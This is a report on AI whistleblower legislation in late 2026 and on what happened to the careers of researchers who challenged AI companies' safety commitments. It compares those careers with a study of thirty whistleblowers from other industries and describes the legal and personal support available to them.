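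Congress had not finished the defence bill by 1 December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by both parties to add limits on chip exports to the bill. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

Democrats will then control both chambers. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and won a House seat in November, has included AI whistleblower protections in his plans, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A Republican president could still veto a new bill, though Grassley's has had Republican support from the start. The White House has already opposed a Utah bill that would have let AI whistleblowers sue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports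 that the bill died in the state Senate after the administration objected to it as a whole.

Congress could also weaken whistleblower protection indirectly, by suspending the state laws it relies on. The Great American AI Act, a House draft, contains whistleblower protections but would freeze state AI laws for three years. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing their own transparency duties on developers. If a federal law suspended California's framework duty without replacing it, a developer could once again skip a promised test without breaking state law, and section 1102.5 might no longer protect an employee who reported it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that none of the three main frontier AI bills proposed by early December, including a revised FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws.

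## What happens to dissenters' careers

Seven of the best-known people who challenged AI safety commitments or norms before 2026 all had skilled and visible work afterwards, and several became more influential. These cases don't show that dissent is safe, because people whose careers went badly are much harder to find.

### Where the best-known dissenters went

The table also includes four people who spoke out in 2026.

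| Dissenter | Setting | Objection | Immediate sanction | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | Too weak | None known; he resigned in May 2024 | Anthropic, by August 2024 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Too weak | Threatened loss of vested equity in 2024, later withdrawn | Head of the AI Futures Project |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI | Too weak | Dismissal in April 2024, cause disputed | Hedge-fund trader |
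| Timnit Gebru | Google | Wrong aim, from 2023 | Loss of her job in December 2020, cause disputed | Founder of DAIR |
| Margaret Mitchell | Google | Wrong aim, from 2023 | Dismissal in February 2021, cause disputed | Hugging Face, by 2023 |
| Yann LeCun | Meta and New York University | Too strict | None known | His own company, after leaving Meta at the end of 2025 |
| Yannic Kilcher | Start-up and YouTube channel | Too strict | Removal of his model and a hostile open letter in 2022 | Member of OpenAssistant and author of a 2023 paper |
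| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | Too weak | None known; he resigned in September 2026 | Public critic of the AI race |
| Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang | OpenAI | Too weak | Dismissal in October 2026, cause disputed | Public critics of OpenAI in November 2026 |

Leike changed employers but kept working on the same problem. Fortune (2024) reported in August that he had joined Anthropic and that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, was joining too. Schulman said he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. Anthropic evidently wanted people with these skills whether or not they had criticised their last employer.

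Kokotajlo now runs a non-profit that forecasts how AI might develop. Coxon, who was then at OpenAI, says he took note when Kokotajlo and others on its safety team left, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. The same profile describes Aschenbrenner, who was on OpenAI's safety team when the company dismissed him, as a hedge-fund trader. The dismissal hardly ruined his career, but he no longer works on a laboratory's safety team.

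Gebru and Mitchell lost their positions at one of the world's richest AI laboratories, but both could then criticise the industry more freely, and Gebru had an institute of her own. LeCun's departure from Meta does not look like a penalty for his views on safety, since the company shared many of them.

Coxon's standing rose the most. He had hardly any online presence before he resigned, and a former colleague at OpenAI described him as a "normal researcher" who was not especially vocal about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Within a month he was due to testify to New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).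 Despite this attention, it is too early to know how his resignation will affect his career.

It is also too early to judge the careers of Korbak, Balesni and Wang. In late November, less than two months after their dismissal, all three were publicly attacking OpenAI's new agreements with outside evaluators, arguing that the terms made it easy for the company to hide things. Zvi quoted them at length. Balesni added that in his last week at OpenAI he had watched auditors haggle over small improvements in access that Sam Altman had already promised.

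Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI publicly accused the three of a "breach of trust". Anyone who hires them to handle confidential material will have to decide whether to believe the accusation, a problem that Leike and Coxon do not have. According to thezvi, most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers. He may be right about the people he reads, but a rival company's lawyers could be more cautious.

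### Objection and setting

Everyone in the table who may have lost a job as punishment for a safety objection thought a company was doing too little. But nearly everyone who made that objection was also an employee criticising an employer, while LeCun and Kilcher were not. The table therefore can't show whether companies punish this objection more harshly or whether employees are easier to punish. A better comparison would include employees who publicly told a cautious company that its commitments were too strict, but the table has none.

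The cases of Gebru and Mitchell don't provide that comparison either. They lost their jobs at Google more than two years before they criticised the 2023 pause letter for aiming at the wrong harms, so Google cannot have been punishing them for that criticism. But their earlier paper on language models had made many of the same points, and the dispute over that paper led to Gebru's departure.

The nature of the objection seems to matter more for where people can go next. Someone who thinks OpenAI is careless can apply to Anthropic, which presents itself as more careful, or to a non-profit that studies catastrophic risk. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August 2026 and later wrote that "we may not survive this". People who think the whole field worries about the wrong harms have fewer employers to choose from, which may be one reason Gebru founded her own organization.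 Those who want fewer restrictions can work for almost any company that publishes its models, or start one.

### People the list leaves out

It is easy to trace researchers who publish papers and give interviews, but almost impossible to trace an engineer who objects to a release, leaves without a statement and takes a job at a bank. Even former colleagues may not know why someone left. Several safety researchers resigned from OpenAI in 2024. Kokotajlo told Fortune he suspected many of them shared his fears about the company, but he could not speak for them all.

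A list of dissenters compiled by journalists can greatly understate the damage to careers if people who did well are easier to trace. Suppose 20 employees leave over safety and 8 of them never find comparable work. If journalists can trace 9 of the 12 who did well but only 1 of the 8 who did badly, 10 per cent of the people on their list will have damaged careers, compared with 40 per cent of everyone who left.

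The Right to Warn letter provides a slightly fairer sample, because people only had to sign it to be included. AIWI has followed up the seven who gave their names:

- Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton each run a non-profit; Hilton's is the Alignment Research Center.
- William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler work at Anthropic.
- Neel Nanda still leads a team at Google DeepMind, and MIT Technology Review has named him among its innovators under 35.
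- Carroll Wainwright has had a technical job since August 2024 at an organisation he does not identify.
- Ramana Kumar's job is unknown, but he leads an open-source project that checks software for the Ethereum blockchain.

None of the seven is known to be out of work, and Nanda signed the letter while employed and kept a senior role. But Ziegler had left OpenAI in 2021, so he had no job there to lose by signing. No one can trace the careers of the six anonymous signatories, who presumably included some of the most frightened.

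### Thirty whistleblowers from other industries

Whistleblowers outside AI have fared much worse. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit. Beri and Baker recorded up to 58 details about each case from interviews, press reports and academic papers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, and almost three-quarters are American.

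The typical whistleblower was a well-educated man in his mid-forties. At least 90 per cent worked for the organisation they reported, usually in a mid-level or executive job, and most of these organisations had more than 10,000 employees. Just over half of the cases involved companies, and nearly all the rest involved government bodies. Fraud and safety violations were the most common kinds of wrongdoing.

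Beri and Baker give ranges because the evidence was unclear in some cases. They counted all of those cases as "no" for the lower figures and as "yes" for the upper figures. The last column converts their percentages into numbers of people.

| What happened | Share of cases | Number out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Any retaliation | 57–67% | 17–20 |
| Harassment | 27–37% | 8–11 |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% | 6–9 |
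| Death threats | 13–23% | 4–7 |
| Career harmed | 43–57% | 13–17 |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% | 7–12 |
| Career helped | 17–30% | 5–9 |

Whistleblowing helped some careers even in this sample. Beri and Baker cite Erin Brockovich, who exposed the American utility Pacific Gas and Electric, received $2.5 million from the settlement and became a well-known campaigner. She did not work for the utility, so it could not fire her.

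The sample is small, and another random draw from the same lists could easily have put the share of harmed careers 15 percentage points higher or lower. It also contains only famous people whose reports succeeded. Whistleblowers whom nobody believed may have suffered more, because they had no public support. But the lists may also contain too many people who suffered harsh retaliation, because it makes a good story.

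Fame alone cannot explain why the AI dissenters have done better, because Beri and Baker's whistleblowers are well known too. Some of the difference may come from how people measure harm. Beri and Baker tried to judge the effect on each career, whereas a table of later positions only shows that somebody found work. Gebru might count as harmed by their standard, since she lost a senior job she had not wanted to leave, even though she went on to run an institute.

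### What applies to AI researchers

The clearest difference is that AI researchers can often work for a competitor. A fifth of Beri and Baker's cases came from intelligence, where analysts who expose their agency can rarely move to a rival one. Leike, Saunders and Ziegler could all work on AI safety at Anthropic after leaving OpenAI. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, although Coxon had just accused the company of behaving irresponsibly.

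Coxon rejects the label "whistleblower", saying he repeated what researchers discuss in private and revealed no company secrets. A future employer may find an opinion easier to forgive than a leaked document. An AI employee who exposes fraud or a falsified safety test would be more like the people in the study, and might be treated more as they were.

Demand for researchers also gives companies a reason to tolerate critics. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks companies are afraid that their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep people. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he argues that holding these companies to account has become a job in itself, for investigative journalists and advocates as well as insiders. He is urging people to do this work, so he has reason to make it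 sound promising. Such jobs usually depend on donors and are unlikely to pay as well as the jobs dissenters leave.

The same demand raises pay, so a researcher who speaks out can find another good job and still lose a great deal of money. Beri and Baker argue that AI whistleblowers may need larger rewards than those in finance because they could be giving up such lucrative careers. They cite Altman's claim that Meta offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

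Dissenters in AI probably face social pressure, as whistleblowers in other industries do. Between 47 and 77 per cent of the whistleblowers in the study faced the prospect of losing social standing and went ahead anyway. Beri and Baker think this pressure may be strong in AI because the industry is relatively tight-knit. A dissenter in San Francisco may meet former colleagues at work, at parties and at the next job interview.

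Data annotators, recruiters and support staff have much less protection than researchers because companies can replace them more easily. The researchers' advantage may not last. Many of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* because they expect companies to automate much of AI research, and a company that needs fewer researchers can more easily do without those who dissent.

### Personal costs and support

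A legal victory may do little to help a whistleblower. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla in Norway after helping to prevent an accident there. According to AIWI, he then faced surveillance and sanctions. His reports to American regulators contributed to the recall of two million vehicles. He won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but he was still unemployed when AIWI published his story in 2026.

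Krupski's is one of six cases AIWI names, and most of the others ended better. Three of the six people founded organisations that now work on AI accountability, and Shane Jones still works at Microsoft, whose image generator he had reported to regulators. AIWI's summary of outcomes accounts for only five of the six. AIWI reports that all six cases led to some change at the company, but its *Case Studies* counts greater public or regulatory scrutiny as an impact, and such scrutiny is almost inevitable once a case is famous.

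Legal help is expensive, and dissenters may need it before they say anything. AIWI knows of legal support in half of its named cases and thinks the real proportion is probably higher. It could not establish whether Gebru, Jones or Jack Poulson, who resigned from Google over a censored search engine for China, had formal legal backing. The Right to Warn signatories were represented for free by Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who approached Kokotajlo after the press revealed OpenAI's exit agreements.

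Dissenters can now get some of this help without a famous professor. AIWI offers free, confidential consultations, connects insiders with pro bono lawyers, and lists organisations that give grants for legal costs. It advises people to see a lawyer before raising a concern, even inside the company, because their legal protection can depend on what they have signed and whom they tell first.

Stress is harder to see from outside. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, 13 of whom reported stress-related health problems, including panic attacks and insomnia. Most AI dissenters have not accused anyone of fraud, so the rate among them may be lower, but publicity alone can be frightening. When Kokotajlo revealed what he had risked by refusing OpenAI's terms, he admitted he was "a bit scared of media attention".

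Public support can make dissenters less isolated, but it can also draw hostility. All six of AIWI's named cases attracted some support, and about 7,000 people signed an open letter backing Gebru. After safety groups quickly amplified Coxon's warning, supporters of faster AI development called his resignation part of a coordinated plot to win regulations that favour the biggest companies. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and only afterwards asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Anyone planning to resign publicly has good reason to seek such advice, though critics may later cite it as evidence of a conspiracy.
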